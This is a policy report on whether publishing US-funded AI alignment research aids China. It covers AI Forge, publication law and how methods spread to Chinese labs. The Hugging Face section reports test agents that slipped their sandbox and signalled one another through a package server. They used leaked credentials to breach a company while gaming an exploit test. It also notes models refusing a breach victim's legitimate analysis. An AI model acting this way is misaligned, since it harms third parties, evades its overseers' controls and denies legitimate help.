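# Does publishing US-funded AI alignment and interpretability research help or hurt the United States against China?

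## What is the dispute, and why would the United States need this research whatever China does?

The United States government pays researchers to study how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and how to understand and test them. Much of this work appears in open papers and public code, which engineers in China can download as easily as Americans can. American officials regard China as their country's main competitor in AI, so people who agree that the research is valuable disagree about whether the United States should publish it.

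*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) argues that sharing much of what safety researchers learn often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all writing in a personal capacity. The opposing worry, described in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, is that many techniques that make AI safer can also make it more capable, so even help with safety could strengthen a rival.

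### What the research is

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If a woman tells an email assistant to clear her inbox, an aligned assistant files the newsletters and leaves the unread letter from her landlord where she will see it. A misaligned assistant, which may be just as skilled, deletes everything because an empty inbox satisfies her literal instruction. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users or a whole society. A Chinese model that does what its developers intend is therefore aligned with them, even if Americans object to those intentions.

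Interpretability researchers study a model's internals or its behaviour to find out why it does what it does. When a bank's model turns down a loan, their research would help the bank learn whether the decision depended on the applicant's income or her postcode. Researchers may look at the numbers inside the model or read the intermediate reasoning that many current models write out before they answer.

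A safety evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do and how it behaves. Before a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website, testers might ask it several hundred questions about doses, pose as doctors to get round its rules, and count the dangerous answers. Evaluators of the most advanced models also measure skills that people could misuse, such as breaking into computers, so developers know which safeguards a model needs.

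### Three separate decisions

The US government has to decide whether to fund this research, whether to let the results be public, and whether to share them actively with China. People often shift between these questions when they argue, although almost any combination of answers is possible. The government can fund work and keep it inside its own agencies, allow publication without ever speaking to a Chinese official, or tell Beijing something in private that it would not publish.

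The US government decides what research to fund through programmes such as AI Forge, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced in June 2026 for university research. Whether to publish the results is a separate decision, and a paper that is open to American researchers is open to everyone.

Active sharing is already under way through diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither step requires Washington to hand over a training method. RAND's commentary recommends roughly this kind of engagement, on risk management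 and incident reporting, because it is less likely to leak technical insight. Its caution was about cooperation between governments, so someone could accept it in full and still think university researchers should publish.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The case for funding this research starts with the current state of American AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing unreleased models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in attacking software. It had lowered the models' safeguards to see what they could do, and had tried to stop the agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own) from reaching the internet or one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got round both restrictions by exploiting an internal server for software packages. They used the server as a message board, found login credentials that other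 people had left exposed online, and on 11 and 12 July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* cites that investigation and OpenAI's own in reporting that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face.

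The agents were trying to pass the test. It included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board were among them. Most agents had already got the answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the grader also checked how a solver had reached it. OpenAI's version did not make that check. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to trying to find a solution. This behaviour resembles that of the assistant with the inbox, but it took far more skill.

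China did not cause any of this. The incident is limited evidence, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards, and products on sale have stronger ones. It also was not what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, because OpenAI stopped the runs. But OpenAI stopped them late. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July.

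A sceptic could answer that OpenAI needed better management more than new science. One of its teams had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what that meant. Casper and Mindermann argue more broadly that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. But part of the failure looks like a research problem. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that complex cheating had become more frequent during the run and that the training had reinforced it. It found this using monitors it had improved after learning what to look for. Catching such behaviour before anyone knows what form it will take is harder, and better management alone will not solve that problem.

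### Three assumptions about China

China's attitude to catastrophic risk is uncertain, so it helps to consider what the research does for American systems under each possibility.

China may be serious about the danger. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Summit statements are easy to make and are weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories do. Even if these are sincere, Chinese caution makes only Chinese systems safer, and OpenAI's agents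 would have behaved the same way regardless. Cooperation would increase the demand for American expertise, because a government that cannot test advanced models well has little to offer in an exchange of testing methods and no good way to judge what it receives.

If China is indifferent to AI safety, its developers will release strong models with little testing, and Americans will end up using some of them. Hugging Face has already used a Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, to analyse the July attack. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Hugging Face used it because leading American models could not tell a defender from an attacker and refused to process the data, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). American evaluators therefore need ways to examine the Chinese models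 that American firms rely on, and American developers need safeguards that stop an intruder without also turning away the victim. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models in general are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so American systems will probably have to withstand attackers with nearly the best tools available.

Even if China races regardless, a US laboratory that cannot trust its own AI agents loses time. The objection to safety spending is strongest in that case, because alignment takes researchers and chips away from the race, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that works on innovation policy, estimates the US lead in model capability at only about eight months. But after the July incident, OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs, quarantined the main model and rebuilt parts of its security. Such delays could grow as companies hand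 more of their own research to AI. The institute warns that matters might get worse if a model inclined to harmful actions had full charge of developing its successors. It also wants a longer American lead, partly so that US companies have room to move computing power from automated AI research into alignment and security. A longer lead would help with that only if there were good alignment research to do.

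So the United States needs someone to do this work under all three assumptions, but that does not settle how much it needs or who should pay. The companies have strong reasons to avoid a repeat of what happened in July, and they hold the models and data that university groups often lack. They also face competitive pressure to put capability first, which the Institute for Progress gives as a reason monitoring and control may fall behind. This supports some public funding, but not a budget of any particular size.

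### A test for low-regret policy

The Institute for Progress offers a way to compare the decisions. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. The institute replied with 23 policy measures and five criteria that each should meet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues present the criteria as a way to keep preparation targeted while they remain unsure whether pacing is worthwhile. A low-regret policy is one its sponsors would still be glad to have adopted if the feared risks never arrived. The criteria were written for measures that deal with AI systems doing AI research, so applying them to science funding and publication extends them beyond their original purpose.

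| The criterion | Funding the research | Publishing the results |
|---|---|---|
| Target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm | Passes: a grant restricts nobody | Passes: a paper restricts nobody |
| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible | Passes: doubts about reliability hold back adoption | Passes, and speeds adoption abroad as well |
| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely | Passes: reliable systems are worth having anyway | Depends on what rivals gain |
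| Avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories and countries | Passes: it makes caution cheaper for American developers | Depends on how rivals use the results |
| Avoid creating a regulator that is likely to be misused | Passes: existing agencies can make the grants | Passes: it needs no regulator |

Funding the research does well on every criterion because its effects are mostly domestic. Publishing it does less well on the third and fourth criteria, where the result depends on Chinese behaviour. If American taxpayers pay for a method of controlling agents, and a Chinese laboratory adopts it for free and spends the savings on a more powerful model, publication will have penalised the country that funded the work, which the fourth criterion forbids. But if the method stops that laboratory's agents from breaking into other people's computers, Americans also benefit.

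The Institute for Progress recommends that companies publish a good deal about the science of AI, because it thinks most leading developers in the United States and China probably already understand the industry-wide technical metrics. It makes an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies could not match, which "may thus be less suited to public disclosure". This advice concerns information held by companies, and a federally funded alignment paper could fall under either the recommendation or the exception.

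### The two channels

Publishing this research affects American interests in two ways, depending on how Chinese developers use it. They can make their systems more controllable, so that the United States faces fewer accidents and attacks that start in China and spread. On this view, safety knowledge is something close to a global public good, which one country can use without leaving less for others. Chinese developers can also use the research to build AI that is more capable, or dependable enough for military and commercial use against American interests. Some of that gain would be capability spillover, an increase in what AI can do that comes from research meant to make it safer. The two effects can also interfere with each other, because better safety tools may lead a developer to move faster, which RAND's commentary compares to driving faster with better brakes.

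How much publication strengthens Chinese AI or makes it safer depends on what Chinese researchers would have worked out on their own. RAND's commentary concedes that they would probably discover most of the same things eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. The concession weakens the hope that publication makes Chinese AI safer as much as the fear that it makes it stronger, because an American paper has little effect on a Chinese laboratory that was about to find the technique itself.

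The question is whether publication prevents more harm to Americans by making Chinese AI safer sooner than it causes by making Chinese AI stronger sooner. The answer may differ between a test that catches cheating agents and a training method that makes a model both more obedient and more useful.

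## What does Washington fund, and are the results meant to be public?

Washington funds tests and training methods. Its most prominent programme began as a recommendation in America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The plan recommended that DARPA lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds a large part of American university science, and CAISI, the government's AI testing body. It also asked agencies to prioritise these subjects in the next national AI research strategy. Its reason was as much military as scientific, because officials cannot easily use a system in defence if nobody can predict what it will do.

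DARPA followed with a programme called AI Forge. In January 2026 it held a workshop where eight frontier AI companies (firms that build the most advanced models) and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen Pentagon and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of research problems. DARPA published the list on 1 June and asked universities to describe what they could do. Its web page, *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130 responses.

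DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university teams, argues that companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This explanation fits some of the problems better than others. A system that stops an agent from carrying files between classification levels has few civilian buyers. But a reliable way to contain agents would have been worth a great deal to OpenAI in July 2026.

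### Fifteen problems

| Area | The five challenges |
|---|---|
| AI interpretability | Finding causes inside a model; explaining failures that build up over many steps; automating explanations; tracing how agents reach decisions; judging scientific results that AI produces |
| AI control | Models that know when to ask for guidance; records of where each component came from; secure sandboxes; correcting an agent while it runs; tests that predict performance in the field |
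| Adversarial robustness | Poisoned training data; attackers who adapt; groups of agents in which an enemy has subverted some; systems that keep learning after release; common benchmarks |

DARPA uses "AI control" to mean techniques that make systems reliably carry out human intent, so the row includes much of what other researchers call alignment.

The first interpretability challenge is to produce causal explanations. Many current methods give only correlations, showing that something inside a model tends to be active when the model gives a particular answer. Suppose an engineer finds a pattern of activity inside a bank's loan model that appears whenever the model refuses applicants from one district. The pattern might cause the refusals or merely accompany them. To find out, she suppresses it, leaves the rest of the model alone and runs the same applications again. If the model now approves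 them, the pattern was a cause of the refusals.

Researchers can already do this for some behaviours in a laboratory. DARPA wants methods that work on large systems and let an operator predict how a mechanism will behave under stress before anything goes wrong. It also suggests applying the same tools to models trained on scientific data to extract ideas that people have not yet had. That use has little to do with safety, and a Chinese laboratory would value it as much as an American one.

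Another challenge concerns failures that appear only after a long run of steps, in systems whose internals the investigator cannot see. For example, an agent that orders supplies for a hospital might record a delivery of 12 single units as 12 boxes on Monday, then cancel an order on Friday because its records show ample stock. An investigator with only the log could replay the week from different points, correcting one entry at a time, to look for the earliest correction that prevents the cancellation. According to DARPA, current methods of this kind work over short interactions. It wants tools that monitor deployed systems continuously and keep records good enough to assign responsibility.

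Such a method needs no access to a model's internals, so an American hospital could use it on a Chinese model, and a Chinese hospital could use it on its own model.

DARPA plans to revise the list every six months and has already done so once. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the home page of the programme's research forum, lists nine challenges in four areas for the second cycle. The new area is assurance, meaning the evidence that justifies trusting a system for a particular job. One of the new control challenges concerns AI systems that run research and experiments by themselves, the same development that worries the Institute for Progress. The page also uses a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the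 federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

### Who gets the money, and on what terms

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request it sent to universities in June, described projects of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher", each lasting up to a year, with several awards annually. Matthew Marge, the programme's manager, gave the same range in a letter that the alignment community circulated on the web forum LessWrong as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, which answers applicants' questions on AI Forge's behalf, puts the cap for the first cycle lower, at $1.5 million including labour and overhead. The cap excludes computing, so applicants list the model credits and processing time they need separately.

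A university can submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge. Riverside Research runs the competition and passes the proposals to a governing council. The council invites some teams to present at a pitch day and then picks the winners, who become subcontractors of Riverside Research for twelve months.

The forum expects teams to release what they build under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0. Anyone who obtains the code, including a company in Hangzhou, may then use it, change it and build it into a product. DARPA's June request was a little narrower. In it, DARPA described sharing intellectual property among the forum's participants, "preferably" under open-source terms, and told universities that could not accept a shared framework not to apply. An open-source licence also does not require anyone to put code online, so a team could conceivably give its software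 only to the forum's members, although any member could then pass it on.

Openness also suits the programme's purpose. DARPA is betting that what it calls pre-competitive research, which rival companies can all use, will lead industry and federal agencies to adopt new methods faster. Companies are unlikely to build on a tool that a competitor owns.

DARPA is much stricter about who takes part. Only American citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project, though a researcher on an H-1B work visa may be a technical lead. Every foreign participant, including a permanent resident, must submit a written justification and a DARPA form with two identity documents, and must be approved before the pitch stage. Someone DARPA screens out could still download the finished code under an open licence, but a team member would also see a company's unreleased models, work that failed, and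 what military sponsors say they cannot yet do, all of which the team can leave out of a published paper. The rules burden American university groups that depend on foreign researchers.

AI Forge has not yet published any results for anyone in China to read. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* lists the first cycle as closed, and the forum's question page shows 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. Teams that start a twelve-month project around the end of 2026 will finish around the end of 2027, though they may publish papers along the way.

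The Pentagon also funds related work. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, October 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million project, led from Rutgers University, to combine machine learning with rule-based reasoning so that AI systems draw more reliable conclusions. The project's researchers plan to build open-source software. In February 2026, DARPA launched CLARA, a programme on AI components whose behaviour engineers can verify by logical proof (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). Both aim at dependable systems, and it would be hard to separate safety from performance in either.

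### Why the default is openness

Most of this research is public because of a Cold War policy. In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences study sponsored by the Pentagon and the NSF concluded in 1982 that a good deal of technology had leaked, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication. The Reagan administration accepted this conclusion and on 21 September 1985 issued National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*.

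The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to industrial development or production. Its policy is that the products of such research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must use classification, which it should consider before it awards the money. An agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report an unclassified project unless a statute provides otherwise.

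Under this rule, an official who is uneasy about a paper on controlling agents cannot informally ask a university to withhold it. He has to either classify the work, which requires secure rooms and cleared staff, or allow it to be published.

Later administrations kept the policy. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that it remained in effect, according to RF SUNY's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions*, a guide for researchers at New York's state universities. A June 2008 Department of Defense memorandum applied it to research under contract. But a president can withdraw the policy because it is a presidential directive, and its exception for statutes lets Congress impose its own restrictions.

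Under US export controls, a professor who shows controlled technology to a foreign student in her own laboratory can be making an export. The fundamental-research exclusion exempts most academic work from these controls. *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a section of the rules administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, excludes the results of this research from the export regulations if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so.

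Several details of the rule matter for a programme like AI Forge:

- The exclusion covers what comes out of the research, and does not cover controlled technology that someone supplies for it. If an AI company lends a university an unreleased model, the model keeps whatever controls it had.
- A sponsor may check a draft for its own proprietary information, or delay it briefly to protect a patent, without spoiling the exclusion. A company that lends the model can therefore ask to see the paper first.
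- If researchers agree to keep results restricted, those results can become subject to export controls, even though nobody classified them.
- Limits on foreign participation count as a national security control. Government-funded results can still qualify once the researchers have met those limits and are free to publish.

The last point explains how DARPA can vet foreigners and still call the work fundamental research. The separate rules on arms exports are stricter. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption* quotes them as saying that university research no longer counts as fundamental if the government funds it and specific controls on access and dissemination protect the results. That would matter for a project close enough to a weapon for those rules to apply.

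### How a contract can close what the policy leaves open

A government agency can also restrict publication through the contract. The standard Pentagon clause, *Disclosure of Information* (2016), forbids a contractor to release any unclassified information about the work unless the contractor has written approval, the information is already public, or the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research and involves no protected defence information.

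Under this clause, a university that has the written determination can publish when it likes. Without it, the university must ask permission at least ten business days before each release, and subcontractors must do the same through the main contractor, according to the text that FindLaw reproduces. The wait is short, but the officer can also refuse. A team on AI Forge would need permission too if its agreement included the clause and it lacked the determination.

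Sponsors tried to restrict unclassified university work while Directive 189 was in force. A task force for COGR, an association of American research universities, examined 138 awards with restrictive terms. In 105 of them the sponsor had proposed limits on publication, and 47 of those used this Pentagon clause. The other 33 awards mostly concerned foreign participants. The survey is old and counted only awards that universities had flagged as troublesome, so we can't tell from it how common such terms were. Universities also did not necessarily accept the proposed limits.

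AI Forge could face the same difficulty, because DARPA wants its methods tested on realistic military problems. A general technique for finding where an agent went wrong contains nothing secret, but a benchmark made from the Army's planning records might. Once protected defence information enters a project, the work no longer counts as fundamental under the clause. In June DARPA asked universities whether they could handle controlled unclassified information and classified research. The forum's current rules require every proposal to qualify as fundamental research, so for now the answers only indicate what might be possible later. It would be sensible to publish the method and withhold the military test cases.

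### Pressure on people, and on papers

Recent attempts to tighten the rules have mostly focused on whom American scientists work with. The Pentagon has been vetting the professors it funds for ties to China, and the AI Forge forms are a small example of the same caution. In Congress, the SAFE Research Act would have denied federal science funding to researchers with recent collaborations in China or other countries designated as adversaries, and co-writing a paper could count as a collaboration. The House included it in its version of the annual defence bill for 2026, but negotiators left it out of the final law after universities lobbied against it.

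If the bill had passed, it would have cut joint work without keeping any American paper from Chinese readers. A scientist at Tsinghua University could no longer have written papers with a colleague at Stanford, but could still have read everything the colleague published. Supporters of such bills reasonably reply that collaborators pass on unpublished know-how, and that American money should not pay to train people who may go on to work for the Chinese military. That argument is about contact between people, so it would hold even if every paper stayed open.

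Senator Josh Hawley went further with a bill he introduced in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled American investors with a cheap and capable model. The bill would have barred Americans from conducting AI research in China or with Chinese organisations, and banned exports of AI technology and intellectual property to China. Read strictly, the export ban might also have covered open publication, since a paper on a public website is available in China. The bill stalled in the Senate Judiciary Committee.

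Neither proposal displaced Directive 189, which still lets researchers publish unclassified federal research. Proposals to delay or select what researchers release would challenge the directive more directly than proposals to restrict their contacts.

### How much of the field is federal?

If Washington decided to keep its own alignment research from Chinese readers, it would control only part of the literature. The size of that part can only be roughly estimated, because nobody appears to keep a reliable count and the field's boundaries are vague.

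If AI Forge made ten awards per cycle, each at the first cycle's cap, and ran two cycles a year, it would spend $30 million annually. That is probably an overestimate, since DARPA talks of "several" awards a year. Assuming another $20 million for the relevant part of other Pentagon programmes and ordinary NSF grants, federal spending would total about $50 million a year.

The British government's Alignment Project offers £27 million, or about $35 million. Open Philanthropy, then the main charitable funder in the field, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in one call for proposals in 2025. Company spending is the hardest figure to estimate. If the American laboratories together employ 300 people on alignment and interpretability, at $500,000 each including overheads, they spend $150 million a year, excluding computing.

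On these assumptions, the federal share is a little under a fifth. It would fall if the companies employ more people or if their computing were counted, and rise, perhaps substantially, if $20 million is too low for ordinary grants. Federal agencies pay for fellowships and general computer science grants that don't mention alignment, and a doctoral student on one of them may write several papers on the subject. Counting papers that acknowledge federal money would therefore give a higher share than counting dollars.

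Federal money has also been combined with private money for some time. In 2023 the NSF set up Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme worth about $20 million, with Open Philanthropy and a related foundation. It paid university teams to study how to make machine-learning systems safe, and the teams published their results in the usual way.

Even if the true share were twice this estimate, classifying all federally funded alignment work would leave Chinese engineers with access to most of the field's output, including papers from the companies closest to the frontier, which decide for themselves what to publish. Federal restrictions would have the most effect where government-backed researchers do work that the companies do not. DARPA chose several items on its list, such as recovering from poisoned training data or defending a group of agents that an enemy has infiltrated, because the companies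 do not work on them.

For 2027 the administration has asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Congress rejected a similar request for 2026, so the cut may not happen. The NSF describes itself on its *Super Intelligence* page as a major federal funder of AI research, and its grants go mainly to unclassified academic work that scientists routinely publish. If its budget halved while AI Forge continued, a larger share of the remaining federal money for alignment would come through the Pentagon, where a contracting officer may have to certify that a project is fundamental research before researchers can publish freely.

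## How do published results reach Chinese labs, and what do the labs do with them?

Engineers at Chinese labs can often read about an American alignment method as soon as the researchers finish writing it up. AI researchers commonly post papers on a free public archive before any journal or conference has reviewed them, and many also release their code. Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Welch and Schneider (2023) that researchers do this partly to prove they had a result first, in *AI's Regulatory Future*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Conferences still review the work, but often after other people have built on it.

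Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, said in the same interview that anyone with basic coding skills, computing power and data can usually reproduce a machine-learning paper and extend it. A method that comes down to one new formula is therefore much easier to copy than a study that needed thousands of advanced chips. Pouget added that companies were becoming more secretive as their research turned into products. If that continues, university work, much of which the government funds, will make up a growing share of the research Chinese engineers can read.

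The Chinese state also runs a system for monitoring foreign science, which Hannas and Chang describe in a 2021 study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The system's legal basis dates from 1958, it supported China's development of nuclear weapons, and they estimate that about 100,000 people work in it. Its staff turn to open sources first, whereas American intelligence agencies use open sources mainly to support secret reporting. According to *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021), China also posts science diplomats to embassies and consulates in 52 countries, where they watch for breakthroughs and look for investments that would suit Chinese firms.

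Both accounts cover science in general and are five years old. An Alibaba engineer has little need for a diplomat's help to find a paper that is widely discussed in his field. The state system is probably more useful for public material that engineers would not look for, such as DARPA's list of fifteen problems, which shows where the Pentagon thinks its AI is weak.

### Working together

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, almost five times as many as the next pair according to Sheehan (2023). They also work together on safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers and stayed ahead through 2022, the last year with complete data.

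But Americans wrote a clear majority of their safety papers without a foreign co-author. A ban on joint papers would therefore leave most American safety research unchanged. The figures predate the recent political pressure on such collaboration, so the Chinese share may have fallen since.

Co-authors do learn things that readers miss. A Tsinghua University student who helps a Stanford group fix a failed training run learns which settings caused the failure, and the group may never write that down. American companies have passed on this kind of knowledge on a much larger scale. Microsoft opened a research lab in Beijing in 1998, and many of its staff went on to found China's leading internet and AI companies or run their technology. In 2015 a team at the lab also introduced residual networks, a design that let engineers train much deeper models, and American labs adopted it as readily as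 Chinese ones did.

### Three methods that travelled

Three published methods give a more exact picture of what Chinese laboratories do with American work.

| Method | First published | Who paid | Early documented use in China | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | Stanford University, May 2023 | US Navy, Stanford and a private fellowship | Alibaba's Qwen2, July 2024 | 14 months |
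| Constitutional AI | Anthropic, December 2022 | Anthropic | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 24 months |
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | Anthropic and a group of outside researchers, autumn 2023 | Mostly private money | Fudan University, February 2024 | About 5 months |

The real delays may be shorter, because a laboratory can use a method for months before it publishes anything about it.

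**Direct preference optimisation** is a form of preference training, which adjusts a model so that its answers match judgements about which answer is better. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The main model then writes many new answers, and the engineers adjust it until the reward model gives its answers high scores. This process needs a lot of computing power and often goes wrong.

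*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed mathematically that engineers could leave out both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Suppose a traveller asks an airline's chatbot for a refund. One answer explains the rules correctly, the other invents a discount, and people prefer the correct one. The Stanford method compares how likely the model is to give each answer now with how likely it was before training. If the correct answer has become twice as likely and the invented discount half as likely, the ratio between them has grown fourfold. At the simplest setting, the formula then predicts that people will choose the correct answer four times out of five. Training pushes such predictions towards certainty, and makes the largest changes on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

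The Stanford researchers acknowledge partial support from the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy. They also thank Stanford's own grant programmes and a graduate fellowship. Outsiders can't tell how much the Navy contributed, but a rule against publishing federally funded alignment research would have affected papers like this one. The researchers presented the work as a step towards AI that is "safe, performant, and controllable".

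Alibaba's engineers cite the Stanford paper in their *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024). They first trained Qwen2 on a fixed collection of ranked answers. Then they had the model write several new answers to each question, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and applied the Stanford formula to that pair.

Five months later, the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) described a different use. Alibaba built about 150,000 pairs of answers to questions in mathematics, coding, logic and following instructions. It labelled answers that passed its checks, such as programs that ran correctly, as preferred and those that failed as rejected. Alibaba was now using a method for teaching a model what people like to train it for correctness. Safety came in at a later stage, which used a Chinese training method and judged answers on harmlessness as well as truthfulness, helpfulness and brevity.

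**Constitutional AI** replaces many of the human judges with a written list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it. Later the model compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and engineers use its judgments instead of people's. Anthropic developed the method to make a chatbot harmless without asking workers to read and rank large amounts of disturbing material.

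The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report describes using this approach for open-ended questions, where no calculator or test program can check the answer. The model voted on the quality of its own answers, and the votes guided its training. The report credits the method with large gains in subjective evaluations, in which judges rate how good an answer seems. It calls this alignment, and the model did come closer to what its developers wanted. But the report gives no evidence that the model became less harmful, and DeepSeek does not publish the principles it used.

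**Sparse autoencoders** are an interpretability tool. A single unit inside a language model often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps both French verbs and tax law, so looking at units one by one explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to rebuild the model's internal activity by combining a few items from a very long list. Many of these items match something a person can recognise, such as mentions of medicine doses.

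Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai first applied the technique to a small model trained on the board game Othello. In October 2024 they publicly released Llama Scope, a set of 256 sparse autoencoders that covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the internals of models, now makes Llama Scope available to American researchers too. Of the three methods, this is the one Chinese researchers adopted for its original purpose.

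They were also academics. The two companies used American alignment methods mainly to improve their products, and a university used one to understand how models work. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit what visitors heard at China's main AI conference in 2026. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, not as a research priority of its own. Some people its delegates met blamed American chip restrictions, which they said left labs with less computing power for tests. Labs that sell models in a crowded market also have an obvious reason to put quality first.

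Chinese institutions adopt tests as well as training methods. Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, runs a widely used evaluation platform called OpenCompass. The platform includes safety tests that other groups developed, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of China's counterparts to a government AI safety institute. One test, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model gives true answers, and another measures how well it withstands inputs designed to trick it. These tests don't change the model, so they serve safety more directly than training methods do, provided that somebody acts on the scores.

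### Whose preferences?

Preference training works with any preference. If a developer marked a polite refusal to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square as better than an accurate account, the Stanford formula would make the refusal more likely, just as it did with the chatbot's correct refund answer. Constitutional AI would make this even simpler, because the developer could add a political one to its list of principles.

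Chinese developers have a strong motive to control what their models say. Asia Society reports that regulators care mainly about whether AI output follows the state's content rules and avoids sensitive topics. HRIC, a human rights organisation that follows digital censorship in China, found in July 2026 that Chinese models still reflected political and ideological restrictions.

The technical reports do not show that any of the three methods produced those restrictions. Under Alibaba's criteria for Qwen2.5, the model should avoid political bias and "treat all topics equally and fairly". These criteria seem to conflict with the restrictions, although a government can call its own view unbiased. Keeping the research secret would not have prevented censorship. Developers can also impose such restrictions with RLHF, which was public years before the Stanford paper, and companies can filter a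 chatbot's answers after the model has written them. American publication probably made political training cheaper and more thorough, but such training would have been possible without it.

### How much safety research China produces itself

As Chinese groups do more alignment research, they depend less on American papers, and Americans can learn more from theirs. The best available counts of Chinese papers come from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety and cooperation on it. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models over the previous six months. In the 2026 edition, it counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Monthly output therefore nearly quadrupled in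 about two years.

Some of that growth may be less impressive than it looks. Researchers hurry to finish papers before conference deadlines, so one month can be unusually busy. Concordia also decides what counts as frontier safety, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality. Still, the number of key groups Concordia named also grew, from 11 in 2024 to 28 in 2026, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab contributed to roughly a tenth of the papers.

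Chinese researchers also work on many of the same problems as Americans. AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, has reported on Chinese papers that measure whether AI agents can copy themselves. Another issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, covers work on agent security and on interpretability.

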